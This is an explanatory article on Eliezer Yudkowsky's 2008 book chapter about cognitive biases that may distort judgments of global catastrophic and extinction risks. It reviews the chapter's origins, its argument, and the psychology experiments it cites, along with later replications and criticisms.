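# Yudkowsky's "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks" (2008)

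## What is the chapter, and how did it come to be written?

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* is a survey chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI). It is chapter 5 (pages 91–119) of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. Yudkowsky reviews about three dozen studies, most of them experiments by psychologists, in which people misjudged probabilities, quantities or values in predictable ways. He did not run any of the experiments himself, and none of them was about extinction, but he argues that the same errors are likely to distort thinking about catastrophes that could end civilisation or the human species.

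Bostrom and Ćirković loosely define a global catastrophic risk as a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion in damage would not count, and an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, but they leave the range in between vague. The worst of these risks are existential risks, which threaten to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically reduce its quality of life. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* changed the second half of this definition to the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential. The Spanish flu was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The editors single out existential risks partly because nobody could learn from such a disaster afterwards. Yudkowsky's title refers only to "global risks", but he mostly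 has extinction in mind.

### From mailing list to book

The book project began in Oxford in 2004. In 2006 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On 4 June that year, he emailed links to drafts of his two chapters for the book to eight mailing lists, several of them for transhumanists or people interested in AI, under the heading *Two draft papers*. He warned that he might not have much time left for editing and asked readers to report any gross mistakes. The other draft became chapter 15, on AI as a global risk. He advised anyone who meant to read both to start with the one on biases, which seems sensible because the AI chapter starts from a bias, the habit of imagining AI as humanlike. He also expected the draft on biases to be useful to anyone new to research on human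 error, whether or not they cared about catastrophes.

The draft of 31 August 2006, which uses the American spelling "judgment", matches the opening sections of the printed chapter almost word for word. In both versions, Yudkowsky writes that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never yet encountered an extinction event. The book adds a footnote with Ćirković's objection that the eruption of the Toba volcano around 73,000 BCE may have come close, leaving perhaps only a few thousand survivors.

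At least one version other than the August 2006 draft and the book was in circulation. *On Cognitive Biases and Markets*, an August 2007 post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, includes a long extract that attributes a remark about people living on flood plains to Kunreuther and colleagues (1993). In both the draft and the book, Yudkowsky credits the remark to Kates (1962). Copies were easy to get because Yudkowsky (2007) put the draft on his website under a licence that let anyone reproduce it unaltered with credit.

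The Oxford Martin School's page on *Global Catastrophic Risks* dates the book to 3 July 2008. Two weeks later the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, held a four-day conference on the same risks. The editors hoped for a broad readership of academics, insurers, policy analysts and curious laypeople, and Yudkowsky wrote his chapter for those readers. He assumes no knowledge of psychology, presents several experiments as puzzles before giving the results, and says he wants to intrigue people into learning more rather than teach them everything they need.

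### The heuristics and biases programme

Nearly all the evidence comes from the heuristics and biases programme, a line of research in cognitive psychology that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman started in the early 1970s. A heuristic is a quick mental method that usually gives a good enough answer. A bias is a systematic error that a heuristic or a motive produces. Yudkowsky's first example is the question of whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter. Most people wrongly say that more begin with R, because "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park". Random errors would tend to cancel out across many people, but a bias pushes most of them the same way, so it could affect a whole society's view of a danger.

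The researchers wanted to understand the mechanism behind the errors as much as the errors themselves. Yudkowsky explained this on a mailing list six days before the date of the August draft, in a thread titled *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006). He wrote that the errors show that a heuristic exists, and that their particular form shows how it must work. He was answering Richard Loosemore, who had suggested that people in one famous experiment might just be reading the question differently from the experimenters. Loosemore also thought that the habits behind the errors might be part of powerful, adaptive ways of thinking rather than plain faults.

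Yudkowsky agreed that heuristics often give useful results, but he did not accept the rival reading of the question. He said that experimenters had tested and rejected it many times, and that he was only reporting "the mainstream conclusions of an experimental science". Loosemore named several psychologists who he said disagreed, including Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater. Yudkowsky looked up two of the names Loosemore had mentioned and replied that he saw no sign that either had worked in the field. That is a weak answer, because a psychologist can have a sound criticism of a research programme without belonging to it.

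Yudkowsky is confident in the experiments he cites. He expects some readers to suspect that they were badly designed. Citing lack of space, he refers these readers to the primary literature and assures them that "the obvious manipulations have already been tried" and that the results proved robust. This assurance covers findings ranging from the conjunction fallacy, for which he cites a summary of failed attempts to explain it away, to others for which he cites a single study. He wrote it several years before psychologists began to repeat well-known experiments on a large scale.

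### The argument in outline

Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, because even villains need a world in which to pursue profit, tenure or whatever else they are after. If people do destroy it, they will probably do so by mistake.
2. Human mistakes of judgment follow patterns that experimenters can reproduce.
3. People who think about extinction use the same minds as everyone else, and high stakes do not make them smarter. Paying subjects for accuracy commonly fails to remove a bias, because they err through not knowing how to do better.
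4. So anyone who assesses these risks should know the patterns.

The chapter gives its claim about mistakes one short paragraph and no evidence, and other parts of the book give reasons to doubt it. Martin Rees, the astronomer who wrote the foreword, worries about fanatics with "the mindset of an arsonist" and mentions people who think the world would be better off without humans. Five chapters deal with hostile acts. But this may not matter much, because someone estimating the danger from terrorists can go wrong in the same ways as someone estimating the danger from a physics experiment. The advice to assessors would still apply even if malice turned out to be the larger threat.

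The chapter's argument depends heavily on the idea that findings about how students rank statements or price insurance also apply to how people judge the risk of human extinction. Yudkowsky gives general reasons to think they do, but no direct test. Near the end, he concedes that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks yet existed, and says there should be one.

Yudkowsky opens with an example of the kind of assessor he has in mind, an imaginary expert who has spent thirty years studying Substance P, an explosive that could wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal hit it. Asked how strong, the expert guesses 4,000 terawatts. Asked for a range that is 98% sure to contain the true figure, the expert gives 500 to 80,000 terawatts and calls 10 terawatts impossible. The procedure looks reasonable, and the Reactor Safety Study, a pioneering American assessment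 of nuclear accidents from 1975, used it too. Yudkowsky sees at least two major mistakes in it. Both involve conditions under which people are known to go wrong, rather than flaws of logic.

Yudkowsky recommends that a committee looking into a possible physics disaster include physicists and someone who knows how experts have misjudged things in the past. He would prefer that this person also be a physicist, because he doubts that a scholar of biases who cannot read the equations could check the work of physicists who know nothing about biases.

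The body of the chapter covers ten topics, in this order:

1. Availability: judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.
2. Hindsight bias: overrating, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was.
3. Black Swans: the writer Nassim Taleb's name for rare, enormous events that lie outside what people expect from the past.
4. The conjunction fallacy: judging "A and B" more probable than A alone.
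5. Confirmation bias: looking for evidence that supports a belief and not for evidence that could refute it.
6. Anchoring, adjustment and contamination: the pull of a number or idea considered first on a later estimate, even when it is irrelevant.
7. The affect heuristic: judging risks and benefits by an overall good or bad feeling.
8. Scope neglect: valuing a benefit or harm almost the same whatever its size.
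9. Calibration and overconfidence: the match, usually poor, between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right.
10. Bystander apathy: the reluctance of people in groups to act in an emergency.

The chapter's ten topics are of different kinds. Black Swans are events rather than errors, and Yudkowsky points out that bystander apathy comes from social psychology. The order is partly deliberate. He puts overconfidence after confirmation bias because he fears that readers who learn only how often experts are wrong will use the fact selectively. He also warns that the ten topics are a small part of the literature.

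### The neighbouring chapters

Yudkowsky and the book's editors, Bostrom and Ćirković, all explain why anyone should study together risks as different as falling asteroids and engineered viruses. The editors give several reasons, including that insights into how people misjudge risk apply to many risks at once. That is why the chapter is in the "Background" part of the book, ahead of the chapters on particular dangers.

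Yudkowsky's chapter sits between James Hughes's on apocalyptic and utopian belief and Ćirković's on observation selection effects. These effects arise when evidence is limited to what somebody was there to observe. Humans could not have observed a past disaster that wiped them out, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that such disasters are rare. Yudkowsky also remarks that humanity has never met an extinction event, but he makes the psychological point that people find it hard to take seriously what they cannot recall. Ćirković's problem would remain even for a reasoner with a perfect memory and no ordinary biases. The editors describe it as more theoretical than the biases Yudkowsky reviews, and as applying to a narrower set of inferences.

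### Early readers and reuse

People were reading the chapter more than a year before the book was published, and some applied it to subjects other than human extinction. Ben Casnocha, an entrepreneur whom Yudkowsky had given a copy, called it the best discussion of its subject that he had read. His May 2007 post, *Heuristics and Biases*, covers all ten topics and relates them to start-ups and salary negotiations, but doesn't mention human extinction. A post at Naked Capitalism described the draft as a "very useful primer" for making sense of that August's turmoil in financial markets, to which the parts on availability and overconfidence seemed most relevant.

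Readers interested in the catastrophes tended to pick out a different passage. Near the end, Yudkowsky describes people who would never hurt a child but who, on hearing of an existential risk, say that perhaps the human species does not deserve to survive. The editors quote this in their introduction, and *Existential Risks*, a blog post of 13 June 2007, quotes from the same part of the conclusion. Yudkowsky himself labels the passage an anecdotal observation, so the part of the chapter most directly about extinction has the least evidence behind it. Academic notice was brief. In *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks* (*Risk Analysis*, 2009), Baum praises the book as an invaluable resource and gives chapter 5 one neutral sentence.

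Meanwhile Yudkowsky was reworking the material for Overcoming Bias, a group blog he wrote for. *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, published on 4 April 2007, overlaps most with the chapter. It has the same list of six predictions from Charles Taber and Milton Lodge's study of political reasoning, in nearly the same words, and the same rule against discussing overconfidence before warning people about their own motives. Yudkowsky writes there that he follows the rule "on paper, or in speech", but does not name the chapter. *Scope Insensitivity*, published on 14 May, has the chapter's example of people who would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. That post reappeared in 2015 in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a collection of his posts, according to the reading list in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Scope neglect*.

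*Burdensome Details*, posted on 20 September 2007, is about the conjunction fallacy. Its title echoes the chapter's line that in forecasting "every added detail is an extra burden". The post differs from the chapter in including a 1981 experiment about Ronald Reagan's likely policies. Yudkowsky used the fallacy as an example again in 2009, in a talk on "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks" at a conference in New York. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) thought it a ridiculous example, arguing that people can find a detailed story more plausible without thinking it more probable.

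## Why might people misjudge how likely a catastrophe is?

Six of the chapter's ten topics are mainly about probability: availability, hindsight, Black Swans, the conjunction fallacy, anchoring and overconfidence. For most of them, Yudkowsky describes experiments on ordinary subjects and then explains, often in a sentence or two, how the same error could distort estimates of the probability of extinction. The experimental findings are usually better supported than their application to extinction.

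### Disasters that nobody remembers

In a 1978 study of availability, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many deaths various causes produce. People knew roughly which causes killed the most, but they severely overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and they wrongly thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. A follow-up study counted the deaths that two newspapers reported, and the errors correlated with the papers' selective coverage at .85 and .89. These high correlations don't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, because the same kinds of death may be memorable to both reporters and readers.

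Yudkowsky's argument about extinction relies more on research into floods. Kates wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains are "very much prisoners of their experience", because the worst recent flood seems to set a limit on the losses they worry about. Burton and colleagues (1978) reported that dams and levees make floods rarer but also make people feel safe enough to take fewer precautions, so the average yearly damage goes up. Yudkowsky generalises that experience of small hazards limits the risks people can imagine, and he infers that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened. He is right to hedge this inference, because Lichtenstein's subjects overestimated rare, newsworthy dangers, and extinction is common in films even though nobody remembers one. Availability alone therefore doesn't settle whether people underestimate or overestimate the risk.

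### Hindsight and Black Swans

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) based an experiment on a real legal case about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge. They told subjects to find the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of flood damage was above 10%. Among subjects who had only the information the city had at the time, 24% found it negligent, compared with 57% of those who also knew that a flood had happened. An explicit warning to avoid hindsight made almost no difference (56%).

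Yudkowsky concludes that people vastly underestimate how much it would have taken to prevent past disasters. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. There had been warning signs, but to prevent the explosion, engineers would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious.

Yudkowsky follows Taleb in blaming hindsight and availability for people's failure to guard against Black Swans. Hindsight makes the past look more predictable than it was, so people expect the future to be predictable too. An investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability looks like a steady winner, but it loses $10.20 on average. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own money when markets moved in an unprecedented way in 1998, and it lost more than $500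 million in one day. People also draw overly specific lessons from such shocks. After the attacks of September 11, American regulators banned box-cutters from planes, when the more useful lesson was to prepare for unexpected events.

Researchers still disagree about how much probability estimates can help with catastrophes. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) responded to Taleb and colleagues' criticism of "superforecasting", a research programme on improving probability judgments about world events. They said the programme was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve quickly, and never aimed to measure the risk of extreme events. Its researchers try to give correct warnings with few false alarms, whereas Taleb wants warnings of systemic risk even if many are false alarms. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to Tetlock's side, asks for proof that better estimates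 actually help decision makers.

The case for tolerating false alarms about extinction looks strong, because nobody can recover from missing a real threat. But Yudkowsky points out that if merely suggesting an existential risk were enough to shut down a project, scientists would stop making such suggestions. He says he does not know how to solve this problem.

### Linda and the detailed story

In the chapter's best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". This breaks a basic rule of probability, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The usual explanation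 is that people judge how well each statement resembles Linda and mistake that resemblance for probability.

At a congress on forecasting, one group of professional analysts rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. A second group rated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher estimates. In another study, business students bound for Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance covering the flight home, $13.90 for both flights, and $7.44 for the entire trip.

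Yudkowsky worries that vivid scenarios will draw money away from defences that are vaguer but more useful. He suggests that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a Chinese nanotechnology attack than for a defence against nanotechnology attacks from any source. The travel insurance study comes closest to supporting this because it measured spending, but the students in it were buying cover for themselves, not choosing public policy.

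Critics have questioned whether the Linda problem shows an error. Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, argued that in ordinary conversation, someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" will take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. He realised that this could not explain experiments in which separate groups see one statement each. In one of these, which was in the draft section Yudkowsky had posted but is not in the printed chapter, one group of students gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people than another group gave to a flood that deadly anywhere in North America. Loosemore suggested that the students with the general question never thought of earthquakes. He may be right, but someone who rates a danger too low because one of its causes did not come to mind has still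 misjudged it, and an assessor of extinction risks could easily do the same.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, had already tested the related idea that people do not take "probability" in its mathematical sense. They gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the conjunction rule. The students then paraphrased "probability" for an imaginary person with limited German. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave none. As Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported, the error also becomes much less common when the question is about frequencies, such as how many women in a group of women like Linda are bank tellers. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attributed this effect mainly to "frequency" having fewer meanings than "probability".

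In reply to objections of this kind, Yudkowsky cites Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, who had people bet on the statements and worded them so that "and" could only mean "and". The error was as frequent with bets as with ordinary questions about probability. He also describes a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The experimenters rolled it 20 times, and the subjects won $25 if the sequence they had picked turned up:

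1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

The second sequence is the first with an extra G in front, so it can never appear without the first. Starting from any given roll, the first has about a 0.82% chance of appearing and the second about 0.55%. Yet 65% of 125 undergraduates chose the second, presumably because it has the largest share of green. Neither Loosemore's reading of "bank teller" nor the ambiguity of "probability" can explain this choice.

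Other experiments support the reply on the whole. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, used bets designed to discourage the reading that Loosemore later proposed, and people still broke the rule frequently. But a defence of the fallacy that Collins quotes in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* includes more mixed evidence. When 60 students chose which statement about Linda to bet $10 on, 56% made the error, compared with 85% of 142 in an ordinary two-option version. So misunderstanding probably explains some of the Linda result but not most of it. The debate continued in 2012, when Tentori published *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, a reply to another paper by Hertwig and two colleagues.

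Asking about frequencies instead of probabilities would be a convenient way to correct the conjunction fallacy, but it is hard to apply to extinction. A forecaster can picture 1,000 women like Linda and count the bank tellers, whereas there is no obvious group of 1,000 human species to count.

### Many ways to go extinct

Researchers have also found that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If a plan has seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If there are seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding them all is also about 48%, so the chance that at least one occurs is about 52%.

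Yudkowsky calls extinction in the next century a "disjunctive event", meaning that it would happen if any one of several things did, whether one of the existential risks in the book or something nobody foresaw. But a list of alternatives makes an awkward prediction, so futurists tend to tell one story. Reassurances often depend on several things all going right. If someone says a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, and the failure of any one could be fatal, each extra reason makes the reassurance sound more convincing but makes safety less likely.

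This is a good argument for adding up the risks, but it doesn't show that the total is large. Seven independent dangers of 1 in 10,000 each come to only about 0.07%. And each route to extinction may require many things to happen. An engineered virus, for example, would have to be made, get out, spread, and reach even the most isolated people.

Spelling out the routes to a catastrophe may not help people judge its likelihood either. In earlier experiments, people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each separate route to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed those experiments and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. The effect is therefore weak evidence about people in general.

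### Anchors and films

Tversky and Kahneman showed people a wheel of fortune that stopped at 15 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, the anchor, and then what the percentage was. The median answers were 25 for people who had seen 15 and 45 for people who had seen 65, and paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap. In a later experiment, which first asked people whether Einstein had visited the United States by a given date, absurd anchors such as 1215 and 1992 had as strong an effect as plausible ones.

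Yudkowsky also cites a supermarket study by Brian Wansink and colleagues (1998), in which a "Limit 12 per customer" sign led shoppers to buy more cans of soup. Journals later retracted a number of Wansink's other papers, so other researchers need to confirm this result. The laboratory evidence for anchoring doesn't depend on it, but the soup study is the chapter's only source for the claim that anchoring is about as strong in real-world situations as in the laboratory. That claim matters to anyone applying these findings to real risk assessments.

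Yudkowsky suggests that fiction can distort people's estimates of catastrophic risk. He complains that journalists bring up the *Terminator* films when they write about AI, as if events in a film were a precedent. He calls this "generalization from fictional evidence" and describes it as a mix of anchoring and availability. He reasons that if a random number on a wheel can shift an estimate, a whole film might shift it much more. That's a reasonable guess, but he cites no experiment in which a film changed anyone's estimate of a risk, and a film differs from a number in many ways.

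### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute collected more direct evidence in 2022 by asking people about extinction itself. In its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) estimated various risks and tried to change each other's minds. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate was 5%.

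The researchers then asked the same members of the public again, using a different question. They gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

Because the form of the answer and the examples both changed, this survey can't show how much each contributed. Other research suggests that both could matter. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports that people gave very different estimates of rare hazards on a "1 in x" scale and an "x in 100,000" scale, even when they had other risks to compare with, though the comparisons tended to reduce gross overestimates. Nobody can check an estimate for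 extinction against records, as researchers can for lightning, so the lower figure may be no more accurate than the higher one.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in a September 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When his team removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger wasn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or just trying to say "very unlikely". If they meant "very unlikely", their answers were closer to a verbal rating than to a probability, and it would be a mistake to use either median in a cost-benefit calculation. He also mentioned Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%.

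At the time of that interview, the institute had not tried the second question on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, in a comment under the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still change an estimate several hundredfold. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, doesn't test this either, because its three versions of the extinction question differ in the cause or the time limit, but respondents answer all of them with a probability.

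### How sure is "a million to one"?

Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to questions such as how many eggs the United States produces. About 20 in 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. When people were asked for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, 38% of answers still fell outside them. In a second experiment, feedback and a long explanation of calibration cut the misses from 34% to 19%, but people were still far too sure of themselves. Feedback doesn't always help that much, as Martin and Mandel (2025) found in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*.

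Experts were overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, each giving a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. People are similarly overconfident about their plans, a bias called the planning fallacy. One group of students finished their theses an average of 55 days after making their predictions, a week later than their own worst-case forecasts.

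Yudkowsky's rule of thumb, based on results like these, is that when an expert puts a risk at a million to one without actuarial data or a precise, well-confirmed model, "the calibration is probably more like 20 to 1". He adds that the conversion isn't exact. The closest evidence he gives is a study in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time, which is 9 to 1.

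The rule is right that an expert's chance of being wrong can matter much more than the tiny probability the expert gives, but it doesn't follow that the catastrophe itself has a 1-in-20 chance. In a choice between two causes of death, being wrong means that the other answer is true. But if an expert's argument that an experiment is safe is wrong, the experiment may still be safe. Suppose 5% of such arguments contain a serious mistake, and that when they do, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The mistakes then add a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times one in a million but far below 1 in 20.

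Yudkowsky includes one of his own forecasts among the bad examples. He had once said there was a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018, but by the time he wrote the chapter this seemed to him "like complete gibberish". He objects to having given such a narrow range for a question like this without knowing where his numbers came from. How AI developed doesn't settle whether he was right to disown the forecast, because a single forecast can come true by luck.

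### Back to Substance P

Yudkowsky's example of an imaginary expert on Substance P combines anchoring with overconfidence. The expert guesses 4,000 terawatts, then gives a range of 500 to 80,000. Yudkowsky says that asking for the guess before the range causes the problem. The expert adjusts down and up from 4,000 until the values start to sound improbable, and stops too soon. The range is therefore too narrow, and a signal of 10 terawatts seems impossible when it may only be unlikely.

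Experiments have not supported the claim about order. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) asked 550 people questions whose answers were percentages. Some gave their best guess before the range and some after it. Giving the best guess first made the ranges no narrower and no less accurate. A 1991 study by Block and Harper had even found that writing down a best guess first improved calibration. The 2020 participants were online volunteers, not specialists, and a percentage can't be wrong by a factor of 100 in the way that a guess about terawatts can. Still, the 2020 experiments resemble the interview much more closely than the wheel-of-fortune experiment does.

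People were overconfident whichever order the questions came in. After Mandel and colleagues scaled everyone's ranges to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the right answer only 62–67% of the time. So an interviewer who asked about Substance P in the opposite order would probably still get too narrow a range, and would still have little reason to accept "impossible" as an answer about 10 terawatts.

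## Why might people who accept a risk care or do too little about it?

Someone who correctly estimates the probability of a catastrophe may still do little to prevent it. Yudkowsky gives several possible reasons, mostly based on experiments on scope neglect, the affect heuristic and bystander apathy. He also proposes one himself, based on hearing people talk about extinction, and psychologists have since run experiments relevant to it.

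### From 2,000 birds to 200,000

Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked three groups of people how large a tax increase they would accept to pay for nets over oil ponds where migrating birds drown. The first group was told the nets would save 2,000 birds, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average answers were nearly equal, at $80, $78 and $88, which is an example of scope neglect.

Yudkowsky also cites a survey about human deaths. Carson and Mitchell (1995) reported that when the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water went up from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, about 600 times, the amount people were willing to pay went up from $3.78 to $15.23, about four times. If payment follows a power law through these two points, then:

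payment ∝ riskᵇ, where b = log(15.23 ÷ 3.78) ÷ log(2.43 ÷ 0.004) ≈ 0.217

Ten times the deaths would then multiply payment by 10ᵇ, or about 1.65. By the same formula, people would pay only about 4.3 times as much to prevent the deaths of all 8 billion people alive as to prevent 10 million deaths. Yudkowsky writes that going from 10 million deaths to 100 million just adds "one more zero on paper for our eyes to glaze over". Two points can't show that the curve has this shape, and a survey about tap water doesn't measure attitudes to extinction, but the calculation gives an idea of how weak the response to large numbers might be.

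Yudkowsky calls valuation by prototype the most widely accepted explanation. People who read about the ponds picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and their feeling about that picture largely determines how much they offer to pay. The number of birds adds a little to that feeling but doesn't multiply it. Other researchers have suggested that people pay enough to get a warm glow of moral satisfaction, or that they have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it in reply to any question about nature. All of these explanations predict that payments will barely rise with the number of birds, so the bird survey can't show which is right.

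Economists use such surveys to value things that nobody sells, a method called contingent valuation. They have challenged the evidence for scope neglect. Both sides had sponsors with an interest in the answer. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, the state funded a contingent valuation study that Carson helped write and later described (Carson 2012), while Exxon sponsored the bird survey.

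Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that the bird researchers had shoppers at Atlanta malls fill in forms. The forms described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so anyone who went by the percentages had little reason to value 20,000 birds above 2,000. Carson concedes that the survey is probably evidence of scope neglect, but he lists over 30 others in which people would pay significantly more for a larger benefit. He attributes the exceptions to small samples, poor design, survey methods that don't encourage close attention, and projects that people doubted would happen. In one survey, people valued preserving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than preserving 75% of them, probably because they found the complete plan implausible.

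Carson's list includes a 1986 drinking-water survey by Mitchell and himself, which is probably the source of the figures Yudkowsky uses to illustrate scope neglect. The same figures can support both arguments because Carson is asking whether people will pay any more for a larger benefit, whereas Yudkowsky's argument requires only that payments rise much more slowly than deaths. Carson's reanalysis of a repeat of the bird survey is also consistent with both positions. Without the two largest answers, the average rose with the number of birds, from $54 to $62 to $88, but this was only a 1.6-fold increase for 100 times as many birds.

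A slow rise in what people will pay isn't necessarily a mistake. Few households could pay 600 times as much for anything, and people may reasonably value the first improvement most. Economists have since argued about how large a response is large enough. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) disagreed with critics who had proposed criteria that couldn't be checked for nearly all past surveys because the data were missing.

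Yudkowsky also writes that people perceive deaths on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold increase feels like an equal step. He cites Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), who found in *Insensitivity to the value of human life* that people thought saving a fixed number of lives was more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate two of the three original studies, which compare choices such as saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 and 4,500 out of 250,000. All three of their attempts at the first study showed the opposite pattern, according to *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. The entry records the overall outcome as mixed. The evidence for the logarithmic scale is therefore weaker than the evidence for the drinking-water result, which doesn't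 depend on that scale.

### Good technologies and bad ones

Valuation by prototype is an example of the affect heuristic, or judging by feeling. In an experiment on airport safety, people rated their support for buying new equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. The average rating was 10.4 for equipment that would save 150 lives and 13.6 for equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives. The researchers thought this was because 98% is clearly close to the maximum, while saving 150 lives sounds only vaguely good.

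The same feeling can affect judgments of both risk and benefit. Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned about large benefits thought the risks were lower, although they were told nothing new about them. Time pressure made people more likely to see risk and benefit as opposites.

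Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the information experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, who rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Telling people that the risks were high lowered their benefit ratings by about 1.0 points, and telling them that the risks were low raised those ratings by 0.7. Telling them that the benefits were high lowered their risk ratings by 0.6. Telling them that the benefits were low did not raise their risk ratings, although Yudkowsky lists that effect among the original findings. Neither this team nor the original one showed that feelings cause the effect, and people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

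The high-benefit result matters most for Yudkowsky's argument, because he worries that enthusiasm about a technology makes its dangers look smaller. He uses himself as an example. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI, then nanotechnology, then biotechnology. He worried more about an engineered virus than about the misuse of nanotechnology, and he writes that AI "gave me not the least anxiety". After working through the problems in detail, he ranked the benefits much as before but reversed the order of his worries, because more powerful technologies seemed to carry more difficult risks.

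This is one person's memory, and he may have felt safe about AI only because he hadn't yet thought of the ways it could go wrong. But Ganzach (2001) found a similar contrast among financial analysts. They judged unfamiliar stocks to be either good (high returns and low risk) or bad (low returns and high risk). With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk. If that applies to technologies, people are most likely to confuse promise with safety when a technology is new and unfamiliar.

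### Waiting for someone else

People may also recognise a danger and still not act because others are present. In an experiment that Latané and Darley described in 1969, smoke came into a room under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75% left to report it. When three people who didn't know about the experiment were in the room together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. Yudkowsky's blog post *Bystander Apathy* explains that the 38% refers to whole groups, not individuals. If each of three people had acted independently with a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have done so in 1 − 0.25³ of groups, or about 98%. For the group figure to be 38%, each person's chance would have to be only about 15%.

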